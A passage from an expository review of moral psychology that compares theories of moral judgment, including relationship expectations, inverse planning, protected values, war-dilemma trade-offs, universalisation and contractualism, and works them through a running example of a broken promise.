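| Equality matching | Equality: equal treatment and balanced exchange | She helped last time |
| Market pricing | Proportionality: reward in proportion to contribution | She is paying for it |

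This can explain why an act is acceptable in one relationship and wrong in another. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* gives the example of cruel remarks about a person's weight, which people tolerate from their parents but regard as taboo from a colleague. Different expectations of the same relationship can also explain some disagreements. If Dana thinks she and her friend exchange favours, and her friend thinks friends help whenever they can, they may judge the cancellation differently even if they agree on the facts. As with norms and perceived harm, though, researchers have to measure what people expect of a relationship separately from how they judge the act.

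Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, used a similar list of four functions: care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating. They asked 423 Americans how far each of 20 relationships *should* serve each function, on a scale from −100 to 100. Housemates scored 87 for reciprocity but 25 for care. Bosses and employees scored 85 for hierarchy and 8 for care.

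The team then chose 12 mild acts that each went against one of the functions, such as walking away from someone who is crying. Another 1,320 Americans, who knew nothing about the four functions, rated how wrong the acts were in one of ten relationships. Earp and colleagues report that the first group's expectations accounted for 63% of the variation in average wrongness ratings. As the only predictor, expectations accounted for 30%, compared with 8% for how likely people thought the act was in real life.

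The team also compared expectations with social closeness, interdependence and genetic relatedness. The model with expectations explained 69% of the variation in wrongness, while a model with any one of the other three explained 44%. None of those three had a statistically significant relationship with wrongness, so the 44% presumably came from other variables in the models, such as how unusual the act was. Expectations therefore added about 25 percentage points.

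The comparison was slightly unfair to the rivals, because each describes a relationship with one number, while expectations describe it with four, one for each kind of act. A single closeness score can't represent that it's worse to refuse an order from a boss than from a sister, but worse to ignore a sister's tears than a boss's. A better rival would let closeness matter more for some kinds of act than for others.

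The results also depended on the function. For each pair of relationships, Earp and colleagues compared the difference in people's expectations with the difference in their judgments. The correlation was 0.69 for mating, 0.50 for care and 0.29 for hierarchy, but −0.10 for reciprocity. The mating result isn't surprising, since people thought it close to "not at all wrong" to refuse sex with anyone except a romantic partner. For reciprocity, the team suggests that their question mixed the strict exchange of favours with the readiness of friends to help each other when needed. A promise to help with a move could be an example of either.

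People's expectations also differ between countries. Earp and colleagues cite research in which people in Mysore, India, expected care from a wider range of others than people in New Haven did. A model fitted to Earp and colleagues' American data might therefore mispredict how people in India would judge a neighbour who doesn't help.

People's judgements also depend on their own relationships with those involved. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people judge the same wrong less harshly when a relative or friend commits it, and more harshly when a relative is the victim. Many also think it right for others to be lenient towards their own family, though not in roles that call for impartiality, such as a professor choosing between students. Dana's sister and her friend's sister could judge the same story differently, while Reddit's users have no tie to either side.

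### Working backwards from an act

Cushman told his participants what Jenny wanted and believed. Outside experiments, people usually have to infer such things from what someone does. According to the *naive utility calculus*, which Jara-Ettinger (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, describes, they assume that others choose acts whose rewards are large compared with their costs:

utility = reward − cost

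Observers then reason backwards, asking what rewards and costs would have made the act worth choosing. This is *inverse planning*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the result:

P(wants | act) = P(act | wants) × P(wants) / P(act)

P(wants) is the probability, in the observer's view before seeing the act, that the person has those wants, and P(wants | act) is that probability after seeing it. P(act | wants) is the probability that someone with those wants would perform the act, given by the softmax rule. P(act) is the probability of the act averaged over all the wants the observer considers possible.

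Suppose Alice walks past a Korean food truck to reach a Mexican one, and the extra walk subtracts 1 from her reward. An observer considers whether Alice much prefers Mexican food, with rewards of 3 for Mexican and 1 for Korean, or likes both equally, with a reward of 1 for each.

1. If she prefers Mexican food, its utility is 3 − 1 = 2, against 1 for Korean. With β at 1, the softmax rule gives her a 73% chance of walking on.
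2. If she likes both equally, the utilities are 0 and 1, and the chance is 27%.
3. If the observer thought both possibilities equally likely at first, the chance that she prefers Mexican food is now 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27), or 73%.

If the trucks had been side by side, the chances of choosing Mexican food would have been 88% and 50%, and the observer would be only 64% sure. The walk makes the choice better evidence of what Alice wants.

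Armstrong and Mindermann proved that inferring people's preferences from their behavior requires assumptions about how they choose. The naive utility calculus is a theory of which assumptions observers make. To predict what observers will conclude about Alice, a model needs only to use the same assumptions, even if they don't describe how Alice chooses.

### Adding the relationship

If Alice and Bob buy one burrito and take turns biting it, most people would infer that they are close, as well as hungry. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, extend inverse planning to cover this. They add a cost for the discomfort of acts that expose people to each other, such as sharing saliva, a bed or a secret:

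discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk measures how much an act exposes two people to each other, whoever they are. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the most intimate. The exponent γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. Intimacy differs from social preferences, since two colleagues may care a lot about each other's success and still not want to share a fork.

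Suppose that biting the same burrito has a risk of 0.8, and that intimacy is 0.8 for two close friends and 0.2 for two colleagues. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the best-fitting γ was 1.51. Then

discomfort for friends = 0.8 × 0.2^1.51 = 0.07

discomfort for colleagues = 0.8 × 0.8^1.51 = 0.57

The full utility of an act is

U = a·desire·goal − b·effort − c·discomfort

where "goal" is how fully the act gets the pair what they want. The same experiment gave weights of 2.93 for a, 3.30 for b and 2.55 for c. Suppose also that the two want the burrito moderately (0.5), that fetching a knife takes an effort of 0.3, and that eating separate halves carries no risk. The softmax rule then gives these chances:

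| Act | Utility for friends | Chance | Utility for colleagues | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave without eating | 0 | 16% | 0 | 28% |
| Fetch a knife and cut the burrito | 0.48 | 26% | 0.48 | 44% |
| Take turns biting it | 1.29 | 58% | 0.01 | 28% |

An observer who first thinks the pair are equally likely to be friends or colleagues, and then sees them take turns, should put the chance that they are friends at about two thirds. If the pair were very hungry (a desire of 1) and the nearest knife were far away (an effort of 0.9), the chance would be only 56%, because even colleagues might then share.

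An observer who knows the relationship can also infer from the sharing how much the pair wanted the burrito. Sharing is stronger evidence of hunger when the pair are colleagues than when they are friends.

### Six experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the model on 1,554 American adults in six experiments. Participants read 16 short stories, each about two people. Before and after learning what the pair did, participants rated whatever the story left out, which could be how much the pair wanted something, how close they were, or how hard the less risky option would have been. Four experiments were about sharing food. The other two were about things like sharing a sleeping bag, lending an unlocked phone or comparing salaries.

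An inverse planner also needs a list of what else the pair could have done. Chen and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3, suggest alternatives for each story and rate every act for risk, effort and how well it achieved the goal. They then applied the formula to these ratings.

The team compared the full model with two reduced ones. One leaves out discomfort, as earlier inverse-planning models did. The other has only discomfort, so it treats risky acts as a direct sign of intimacy. The correlations in the table compare the full model's predictions with the average change in people's ratings in each condition, for stories the team had not used to fit the model. The gains measure how much better the full model predicted individual answers, in log-likelihood per participant. A gain of 0.08 means it made a typical participant's answers, taken together, about 8% more probable.

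| Experiment | People | They inferred | Correlation | Gain over model without discomfort | Gain over discomfort-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, food | 481 | Desire | 0.992 | 0.08 | 3.30 |
| 1b, food | 237 | Desire and effort | 0.993 | 0.34 | 5.74 |
| 2a, food | 239 | Relationship | 0.992 | 4.48 | 0.08 |
| 2b, food | 120 | Relationship and effort | 0.988 | 2.57 | 3.11 |
| 3a, other | 239 | Desire and effort | 0.990 | 0.15 | 4.30 |
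| 3b, other | 238 | Relationship and effort | 0.982 | 2.21 | 1.77 |

The correlations are nearly as high as the noise in people's ratings allows, and only the full model reproduced the whole pattern. For instance, people took biting the same burrito as weaker evidence of intimacy when a knife was hard to get, as in the worked example. Weights from the food stories also predicted the other stories well, with a correlation of 0.977.

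The large gains are less informative, because a model without discomfort can't infer a relationship and a model with only discomfort can't infer desire. The gains are much smaller where the reduced model can make the inference, as with the model without discomfort in experiment 1a and the discomfort-only model in 2a. So the relationship seems to have a reliable but small effect on what people infer about desire.

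In experiments 1b and 3a, the preregistered version of the model did no better than the version that left out discomfort. After looking at the errors, Chen and colleagues gave some alternatives more weight. The table shows the results with that change, which still needs testing on new data.

The high correlations are between averages, so they also don't show how much individuals disagreed. Differences between the stories and conditions explained only 24% to 50% of the variation in individual answers, depending on the question. The shape of the discomfort formula is uncertain, because the best-fitting γ ranged from 0.32 to 3.10. Two friends with an intimacy of 0.8 would feel 60% of the discomfort of people in the most formal relationship if γ were 0.32, but less than 1% if it were 3.10.

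### From inferred wants to blame

Chen and colleagues' model predicts what observers infer about people's wants, their relationship and the obstacles they faced, but not whether observers approve of or blame them. In the model, discomfort lowers utility for the two people in the story, and no participants rated whether sharing the burrito was wrong.

The model also treats each pair as a single planner with one shared goal. This assumption suits Alice and Bob, who both want to eat, but not Dana and her friend, who want different things. The model can't represent one person deceiving the other or going along reluctantly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such cases would require modelling each person's beliefs separately.

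*The Naïve Utility Calculus* claims more broadly that the same kind of reasoning lets people work out who deserves praise or blame. This reasoning could supply some of what they need. An observer might infer from Dana's choice that she wanted the $200 more than she wanted to help, and from her lie that she expected her friend to mind. To reach a verdict, the observer would also need weights for belief, desire, outcome and relationship. Cushman measured the effects of belief, desire and outcome, and Earp and colleagues measured those of relationships, but they used different stories and scales, so their results don't show how to combine these effects.

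## Do people weigh moral values against each other or follow rules?

The simplest way to combine considerations such as intention, outcome and closeness is to give each a weight and add them up, as a utility function does. This assumes that enough of one good makes up for a loss of another. If $200 doesn't justify Dana's breaking her promise, some larger sum should. But many people say that no benefit could justify certain acts. If they mean it, they reject the continuity axiom, and no finite weight will predict their judgments. They may instead be following rules, which can settle a case without comparing amounts.

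### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

A *protected value* is a value that a person says must not be traded for money or other ordinary goods. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) proposed that such values come from rules about actions, so that people care about taking part in something as well as about its results. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes three findings that fit this idea. People with a protected value for forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. They tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They are also less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. Someone who cared only about how much forest was left would disagree with all three judgments.

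In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people react when someone else considers trading off a sacred value, such as a life. They call weighing a sacred value against money a *taboo trade-off*, and choosing between two sacred values a *tragic trade-off*. In one experiment, politically active students judged sales of ordinary things, such as houses, and sales of things like votes, body parts and adoption rights. The researchers measured outrage by combining anger, harsh judgments of anyone who would allow the sale, and a wish to punish or avoid them. Outrage averaged 2.68 out of 7 for the ordinary sales and 4.48 for the second group, though the 12 libertarians showed little outrage at either.

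Liberals and conservatives were also more willing to campaign against the sale of adoption rights if they had just read a list of taboo trade-offs (about 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.4). Tetlock and colleagues call this *moral cleansing*: people reaffirm a value after merely thinking about trading it away. The researchers concede that the list may simply have made the threat seem more real.

In a second experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital director. In four versions, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on the hospital's other needs. When he chose Johnny, average outrage was higher if he had thought for a long time (3.43) than if he had decided quickly (1.51). In the other four versions, Robert had one liver for two dying boys, and people judged him less harshly if he took his time (3.18)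 than if he decided quickly (4.37).

Tetlock and colleagues argue that comparing a life with money already betrays the value of the life. But people who weigh values could react in the same way. Observers might use inverse planning to infer from Robert's hesitation that he valued a child's life and $1 million nearly equally, which would appall someone who gave the life a very large but finite weight. The experiment also measured how people judged Robert, not how they would spend a hospital's money themselves.

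### How firm are the refusals?

Baron and Leshner suspected that people call a value absolute before they have thought about exceptions. They asked some participants to imagine a benefit great enough to justify acts such as causing a species to die out. Among people who did this for half of the acts, absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% for those acts and hardly changed for the rest (46% and 47%). Being asked for exceptions suggests to people that some exist, so a few participants may have changed their answers to please the researchers.

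Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 49 people decided whether to approve a new kind of wheat. It could bring benefits such as less child malnutrition, but it might also do harm, such as wiping out a wild plant. The table shows how often they approved the wheat when the benefit was certain. The last column covers cases where the same person had said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then.

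| Chance of harm | Approved, value not protected | Approved, value protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |

If an extinction were infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of one would be infinitely bad, and nobody in the last column should have approved. But Baron and Leshner note that people may treat a very small chance as zero, so in another experiment they also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. People were more willing to accept smaller harms, and the amount mattered about as much for protected values as for others. This contradicts the claim that quantity is irrelevant to protected values.

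The wording of a trade-off also affects whether people accept it. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) reports that some people are more willing to sacrifice a protected value to prevent a loss than to achieve a gain. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Robert could do this by describing the $1 million as money for equipment that would save other children.

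However, *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that people with strong protected values for the environment gave the same answers whether the researchers described outcomes positively or negatively, while people with few such values did not. The first group's values also more often required action than prohibited it. Some protected values may therefore be firmer than others.

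### Weighing lives against lives

Most moral dilemmas in psychology experiments offer only two extreme options, so they can't show whether people would prefer something in between. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) gave 1,745 American adults a dilemma with intermediate options. In the dilemma, one country is certain to win a war against another, but it can end the war sooner by bombing civilians, which saves a larger number of soldiers on both sides. Participants chose how many civilians to sacrifice in 21 versions with different numbers. They then repeated the task with a change to the story, such as the soldiers having volunteered.

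Of the participants, 71% chose at least once to sacrifice some of the civilians but not all. This conflicts with one reading of the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory, in which an alarm-like emotion makes people reject harming bystanders, while slower reasoning lets them count the lives at stake. Fiery Cushman and Greene had suggested that this emotion can't be weighed against other considerations, which would rule out compromise.

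Guzmán and colleagues then tested whether the compromises were consistent, using a test from economics called the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. Suppose Ruth makes the three choices below. Each option lists, in millions, the civilians spared and then the soldiers saved.

| Version | Options | Ruth's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0), (1, 2), (0, 4) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (1, 3) |
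| 3 | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (0, 6) |

The first two choices are compatible, but the third contradicts the second:

1. In version 2, Ruth passes over (0, 7), so she finds (1, 3) at least as right. Since (0, 7) is better than (0, 6), she must rank (1, 3) above (0, 6).
2. In version 3, she passes over (1, 4), so she finds (0, 6) at least as right. Since (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), she must rank (0, 6) above (1, 3).

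No utility function can rank each of two options above the other. If she had chosen (1, 4) in version 3, all three choices would have been consistent with one another.

A person could make up to 152 such contradictions over the 21 versions, and random answers typically produce 61. People who always spare every civilian, or always save every soldier, automatically make none, so the important group is the people who compromise. Among those who compromised in the basic story, 59% made no contradictions. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people by drawing each answer at random from the real answers to that version, and almost none of these simulated people avoided contradictions.

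The average answers closely fit a function that, with one exponent rounded, is

rightness = √(w·civilians spared) + √((1 − w)·soldiers saved)

The weight w on civilians was 0.61 in the basic story, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. If 6 million soldiers are at risk and each civilian sacrificed saves 1.5 of them, the best choice under the function in the basic story is to spare about 2.0 million of the 4 million civilians and save 2.9 million soldiers. If the soldiers volunteered, the best choice is to spare 2.9 million civilians and save 1.6 million soldiers. These weights describe an average and might not match any one person.

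Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people unconsciously weigh values and choose whatever is most right, and that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises. The second claim is too strong. Someone who always sacrifices half of the civilians would also pass the test for consistency, at least where the numbers divide evenly, because those choices maximise the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. Some individuals may have followed this rule, but it can't explain the average answers, since people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian's death saved more of them. Passing the test also reveals little about how someone decides. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, even worms choose food as if they were maximising utility.

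Greene has replied that his theory doesn't rule out compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer in *Reply to Greene* that the theory still can't explain why people's compromises are consistent.

These results don't refute the work on taboo trade-offs, because the war dilemma trades lives for lives. Similarly, when people in Baron and Leshner's research thought of exceptions to their protected values, 20 of the exceptions involved trading like for like, such as one species for several, and only nine involved trading the value for something else. People may well weigh lives against lives and still refuse to weigh them against money.

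### "What if everyone did that?"

People sometimes condemn an act that harms nobody and breaks no existing rule. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) explains some of these judgments by *universalisation*, or asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. This is different from asking what would happen if everyone did it, since most people wouldn't become dentists even if everyone felt free to.

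In their main experiment, participants read about John, who is on holiday at a lake where 20 people fish. A new hook would let him catch far more. The fish will be fine if fewer than three people use it, but will die out if more than seven do. John knows that nobody else will use it. In one version, the others don't want to use the hook, and 76% of participants thought it acceptable for John to use it. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided against it to protect the fish, and 44% thought it acceptable. The consequences of John's act are the same in both versions, so a utility function over actual outcomes can't explain the difference.

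Participants might have inferred a norm from the others' restraint. To check this, Levine and colleagues ran another experiment in which the others always had the same personal objection to the hook, and only the effect of widespread use varied. When widespread use would destroy the fish, 51% found John's act acceptable, compared with 93% when it wouldn't.

Their model applies the softmax rule to two imagined worlds:

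P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ·[U(0) − U(n)] + b))

U(0) is how well things go if nobody uses the hook, and U(n) is how well they go if all n people who want to use it do. The number τ sets how much the difference between the two matters, and b sets how strict people are when there is no difference. For example, if the loss of the fish counts as 1, then τ = 1.4 and b = −1.15 give 76% when the hook would do no harm and 44% when it would.

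Two parameters can fit any two percentages, so Levine and colleagues tested the model with six values of n and two versions of the lake, one where the fish died out at seven users and one where they died out at 13. Approval fell at the right point in each version, and one pair of parameters fitted both. However, this result describes only the 27% of participants whose answers depended on n. Of the rest, 55% always approved of John's act and 18% never did. Half of the original 700 participants had already been excluded for failing questions about the story. So only a minority of people seem to universalise in cases like this one. People also found universalisation a less convincing explanation of why it is wrong to hit someone or share unfairly.

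### When may someone break a rule?

Universalisation can produce a rule such as "don't use the hook", but it doesn't specify when people would allow an exception. Baron and Leshner offered 50 people several ways to explain their view of acts such as dumping waste in a river. In 38% of cases, people couldn't imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable. In 28%, they thought it unacceptable as a general rule but would make exceptions if they were sure enough. In 9%, they thought justified exceptions exist but people can't recognise them, so it is best never to allow any. Utilitarian philosophers have made this argument about terrorists, who tend to be convinced that they serve a greater good but are almost always wrong.

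Exceptions also depend on the stakes. In six versions of the war dilemma that offered only the two extremes, Guzmán and colleagues found that more people were willing to sacrifice the civilians when each death saved more soldiers. Judgments also depend on whether people consider the options separately or together. Bartels (2008) found that people's support for moral rules affected their approval of a harmful decision when they judged it by itself. When they judged both options together, their approval depended on the total harm but not on whether someone caused the harm or merely allowed it. A dataset of single acts may therefore make people look more bound by rules than a dataset of comparisons would.

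### Rules as a substitute for agreement

*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of the same name that tries to explain why people use both rules and weighing. It suggests that the ideal way to settle a conflict might be for everyone affected to meet and agree on what to do. This is usually impractical, so people use shortcuts that approximate the agreement with less effort. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this research, counts universalisation among these shortcuts, along with *virtual bargaining*, in which a person imagines what the parties would agree to.

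Suppose Dana's friend could hire a helper for $120. If Dana phoned her, they might agree that Dana will work the $200 shift and pay for the helper, which leaves Dana $80 better off and the friend no worse off. If Dana couldn't reach her friend, she could imagine the conversation. If she had no time to do that, she could follow the rule "keep your promises", which most people would agree to. The rule costs her $80 here, but following it is still sensible if finding a better option would take more effort than $80 is worth. On this account, Dana's lie is worse than an honest cancellation because it prevents the friend from bargaining.

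The fishing experiments give this theory only indirect support. Participants may have asked what everyone would agree to, or they may have added up everyone's welfare in the imagined world. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish the two.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, also explain rules as a way to save effort, but they start from a different ideal. In their model, the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less. Nobody can calculate this in full, so people must limit both *breadth* (b, the number of people and relationships they consider) and *depth* (H, the number of steps ahead they look). The cost of thinking is

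cost = k₁·b + k₂·b·Hᵖ

where k₁, k₂ and p are constants. If all three equal 1 and a person can afford a cost of 120, she can look 11 steps ahead when b is 10, but only two steps ahead when b is 40. Two people with the same values may therefore disagree because one considers more people and the other looks further ahead.

In this model, rules save effort because any option that breaks one gets a value of minus infinity and needs no further examination. But as a person considers more people and looks further ahead, each option is more likely to break some rule, and there may eventually be no acceptable options left. This doesn't seem to happen to people often. When Baron and Leshner made two protected values conflict, participants judged both sacrifices wrong in only 7% of cases and neither wrong in 66%. Rules with exceptions fit these answers better than absolute barriers do.

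Kanwal and colleagues treat contractualism as one more shortcut, in which a person considers only a few people but looks far ahead, and picks the option that is best for whoever does worst. Resource-rational contractualism instead treats agreement as the ideal that people approximate. The two theories should therefore make different predictions about people who have plenty of time to think. Suppose a plan makes nine housemates better off by 2 each and the tenth worse off by 10, and nobody can compensate her. If people are approximating total welfare, more thought should lead them to approve the plan, because the total gain is 8. If they are approximating an agreement, more thought should make them notice that the tenth housemate would refuse. Kanwal and colleagues report no data from people, so this is untested.

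### Telling a large weight from a rule

A single refusal can't show whether someone follows a rule or gives a value an enormous weight. Suppose a harm is a million times as bad as some benefit is good. A person who weighs them will accept the benefit if the chance of harm is below one in a million. If the benefit becomes ten times as large, she will accept a chance of up to one in 100,000. If instead the harm has ten times as many victims, her limit will fall to one in ten million. Someone who follows a strict rule will refuse in every case, or will have a limit that doesn't change with the benefit.

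An infinite weight isn't a useful way to represent the rule, and Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues question whether the idea is coherent. Any chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so a person with such a weight would have no reason to prefer a 1% risk of that loss to a 50% risk.

Baron and Leshner's results suggest that people weigh moral values against each other. Even for protected values, people approved the wheat more often when the benefit was more likely. With a one in ten million chance of harm, approval rose from 13% when the benefit had a 10% chance to 43% when it was certain. But these are averages across people, and they could rise smoothly even if each person followed a rule with a different exception. Researchers would need to vary the benefit and the risk many times for the same person, and check whether the highest risk she accepts changes in proportion to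 the benefit or jumps.

Guzmán and colleagues did collect many answers from each person, but their test can't identify rules of this kind. Across both stories, 367 people gave the same extreme answer every time, and they would have passed whether they followed a rule or gave one value a large weight. Each civilian's death saved at most seven soldiers. Raising that number to 7,000 might separate people who follow a rule from people who weigh values, and putting money on one side would test taboo trade-offs directly.

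These tests assume that people put weight on outcomes. A person might instead put a large weight on her own acts, such as breaking a promise, and so refuse in many of the same cases as someone who follows a rule. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking whether she would break one promise today if this were the only way to avoid breaking five next week. She will break it if she is minimising the number of promises she breaks, and keep it if she is following a rule against breaking promises.

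## Do the theories agree about the same case?

Dana promised to help a friend move house, took a $200 shift instead, and told her friend she was ill. Six kinds of theory apply to this case. Two predict what Dana does, and four predict how others judge her. The numbers below are invented unless a source is named. Where a theory has no rule for combining them, the rule is invented too.

### What will Dana do?

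The Fehr–Schmidt function needs a payoff for each person. Suppose a day's work costs Dana $80 in effort, whether she carries boxes or works the shift, and her friend has to pay $120 for a helper if she cancels. Helping leaves Dana at −80 and her friend at 0. Cancelling leaves Dana at 120 and her friend at −120. With Nunnari and Pozzi's average weights of 0.467 for being behind and 0.331 for being ahead,

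U(help) = −80 − 0.467 × 80 = −117

U(cancel) = 120 − 0.331 × 240 = 41

So Dana cancels, and she would help only if her weight on being ahead were about 0.99, just under the maximum that Fehr and Schmidt allowed. Oddly, she would cancel even if the shift were unpaid, because helping puts her behind her friend and the function has no separate term for her friend's welfare.

To apply the theory of basic values, suppose the shift serves achievement as much as cancelling goes against benevolence. Subtracting Dana's centred score for benevolence from her score for achievement gives 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5, so she helps. Her original scores give the same difference, because there is one value on each side. But the difference is no larger than the typical error in one score. It also isn't clear that the two values conflict. They are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, but *Validating the dual evolutionary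 foundations of political values in a US sample* reports that people who rated achievement highly tended to rate benevolence highly too.

### How will others judge her?

Suppose Ruth hears the story, and her scores on the MFQ-2 are 4 out of 5 for care and 3.5 for loyalty. A coder who rates Dana's violation of care at 0.5 and of loyalty at 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, might calculate 4 × 0.5 + 3.5 × 0.8 = 4.8. Moral foundations theory has no cut-off above which Ruth would call an act wrong, so the number is useful only for comparing acts. The coding is also debatable, because none of the six foundations is about honesty or promises. A broken promise fits more obviously into morality-as-cooperation, under reciprocity.

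Dyadic morality predicts Ruth's judgment from her estimate of the harm alone. If she rates the harm 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, she should rate the act's wrongness at about 3. A lie the friend never discovers doesn't affect her judgment unless she thinks being deceived is itself a harm.

In the relationship theories, the wrongness of cancelling depends on what Ruth expects of friends. Suppose she rates the care she expects at 80 for friends and 0 for strangers, on Earp and colleagues' scale from −100 to 100. If wrongness is half the expected care, plus 20 for breaking a promise to anyone, cancelling on a friend scores 0.5 × 80 + 20 = 60.

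Universalisation, as Levine and colleagues describe it, compares a world where nobody feels free to do what Dana did with one where everybody does. Imagine 100 people who each rely on one such promise this month, 40 of whom would cancel for $200 if they felt free to. Each cancellation earns one person $200 and costs another $120, so the 40 cancellations produce a net gain of $3,200. But if more than 30 people cancel, nobody trusts such promises any more, which costs each of the 100 people $60. The net loss is $6,000 − $3,200 = $2,800, so Dana's act is wrong. If lost trust cost each person only $30, her act would be acceptable.

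*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) instead tests whether an act would still achieve its purpose if everyone did it. In one example, Karli falsely promises to repay Jan in order to get money for travel. If everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them, so Karli couldn't get the money this way. Dana's excuse fails for a similar reason, because it protects her friendship only if people believe such excuses. But she could earn the $200 even if nobody believed her, so the test rules out the lie more clearly than the cancelling.

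| Theory | Inputs | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality aversion | Both people's money and effort | Dana cancels | The promise, the lie and the friendship |
| Basic values | Dana's scores and the goals each option serves | Dana helps, narrowly | How to combine goals |
| Moral foundations | Ruth's scores and how far the act goes against each foundation | Wrong (4.8) | Honesty, and what Dana gains |
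| Dyadic morality | Ruth's estimate of the harm | Mildly wrong (3 out of 7) | Wrongs without a victim |
| Relationship | What Ruth expects of friends | Wrong (60 out of 100) | What Dana gains and her friend loses |
| Universalisation | How many people would cancel, and the effects | Wrong (a loss of $2,800) | Who the friend is |

None of the six results shows whether cancelling was good for Dana.

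### Changing three facts

In the first variant of this case, the friend is a stranger. In the second, Dana really is ill and stays at home without pay, and helping would take effort equivalent to a $200 loss for her. In the third, the shift pays $2,000.

| Theory | Original story | Stranger | Real illness | $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality aversion | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
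| Basic values | Helps (−0.5) | Tie (0) | Depends on the scale | Cancels (+0.1) |
| Moral foundations | Wrong (4.8) | Less wrong (2.0) | Not wrong (0) | Wrong (4.8) |
| Dyadic morality | Mildly wrong (3) | Less wrong (2) | Not wrong (1) | Mildly wrong (3) |
| Relationship | Wrong (60) | Less wrong (20) | Not wrong (0) | Wrong (60) |
| Universalisation | Wrong (−$2,800) | Wrong (−$2,800) | Acceptable (+$400) | Acceptable (+$1,880) |

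All four theories of judgment predict that people will excuse real illness, so asking people about that version wouldn't help to choose between the theories. Asking about the other two changes would be more informative.

If a stranger replaces the friend, the relationship score falls by two thirds, but universalisation gives the same result as before because it treats everyone alike. Basic values now give a tie. Schwartz's benevolence covers only people one is close to, so a stranger's welfare comes under universalism, and Dana's centred score for universalism is 0.6, the same as for achievement.

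A wage of $2,000 makes Dana's act acceptable under universalisation if she is the only one of the 100 with such an offer, because trust survives and the gain is $1,880 ($2,000 − $120). But this depends on how we describe what people feel free to do. If they feel free to cancel for *any* better offer, 39 others will cancel for $200, and the group will be $1,000 worse off. The table's result for basic values is based on the assumption that ten times the pay serves achievement twice as well, but Schwartz's theory has no rule for this.

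The result for real illness under basic values is even less certain. Staying at home protects Dana's health, which Schwartz's theory has counted under security. With her centred scores of 0.1 for security and 1.1 for benevolence, Dana would stay in bed only if staying at home mattered 11 times as much to her security as cancelling matters to benevolence. With her original scores of 4.5 and 5.5, about 1.2 times would be enough.

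### Different questions

Some of the theories differ because they answer different questions. Dana can cancel even if other people, and perhaps Dana herself, think it is wrong.

Basic values and moral foundations also differ partly in this way. *Varieties of Values* (Jung and Clifford, 2024) surveyed 863 Americans about 21 values taken from both theories and from research on politics. People who endorsed a value rated how closely it was connected to their beliefs about right and wrong, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.25 for care, 4.18 for fairness, 3.98 for benevolence, 3.78 for loyalty and about 3 for achievement. So when Dana weighs achievement against benevolence, most people would probably see only benevolence as strongly moral.

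Whether people see a value as moral affects how they treat those who disagree with them about it. *The importance of moral fit to expectations of academic and professional wellbeing* suggests that someone who values stimulation might find a person who prefers security dull, but not immoral. Jung and Clifford tested a similar idea by describing imaginary people who agreed or disagreed with participants about a value, then asking how comfortable participants would be having each person look after their house. On a scale from 0 to 1, disagreement lowered comfort by 0.03 when participants didn't see the value as moral at all, and by 0.13 when they saw it as strongly moral.

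### Real contradictions

Theories contradict each other when they make different predictions about the same choice or judgment. This can happen because they differ on whether people value outcomes, acts, goals or relationships. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) compares ten definitions of values. Several, including Rokeach's, cover both ways of acting and the ends people pursue, so people can care about both. The conflict arises when a theory includes only one of them. For example, the Fehr–Schmidt function depends only on outcomes, but people in Gneezy's experiment seemed to care about lying itself.

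Dyadic morality and moral foundations theory conflict in a similar way. If another helper turned up and Ruth saw no harm in what Dana did, only moral foundations theory would allow that Ruth could still condemn Dana as disloyal.

The theories also disagree about whether values share one scale. The Fehr–Schmidt function measures everything in money, as does universalisation in the example above, so enough money can make up for a broken promise. Dyadic morality also has a single scale, but it measures only harm, so Dana's pay doesn't count. Schwartz's values and the moral foundations are each scored separately, with no rule for trading one off against another. The Kantian test has no scale, so the lie fails the test whatever the wage.

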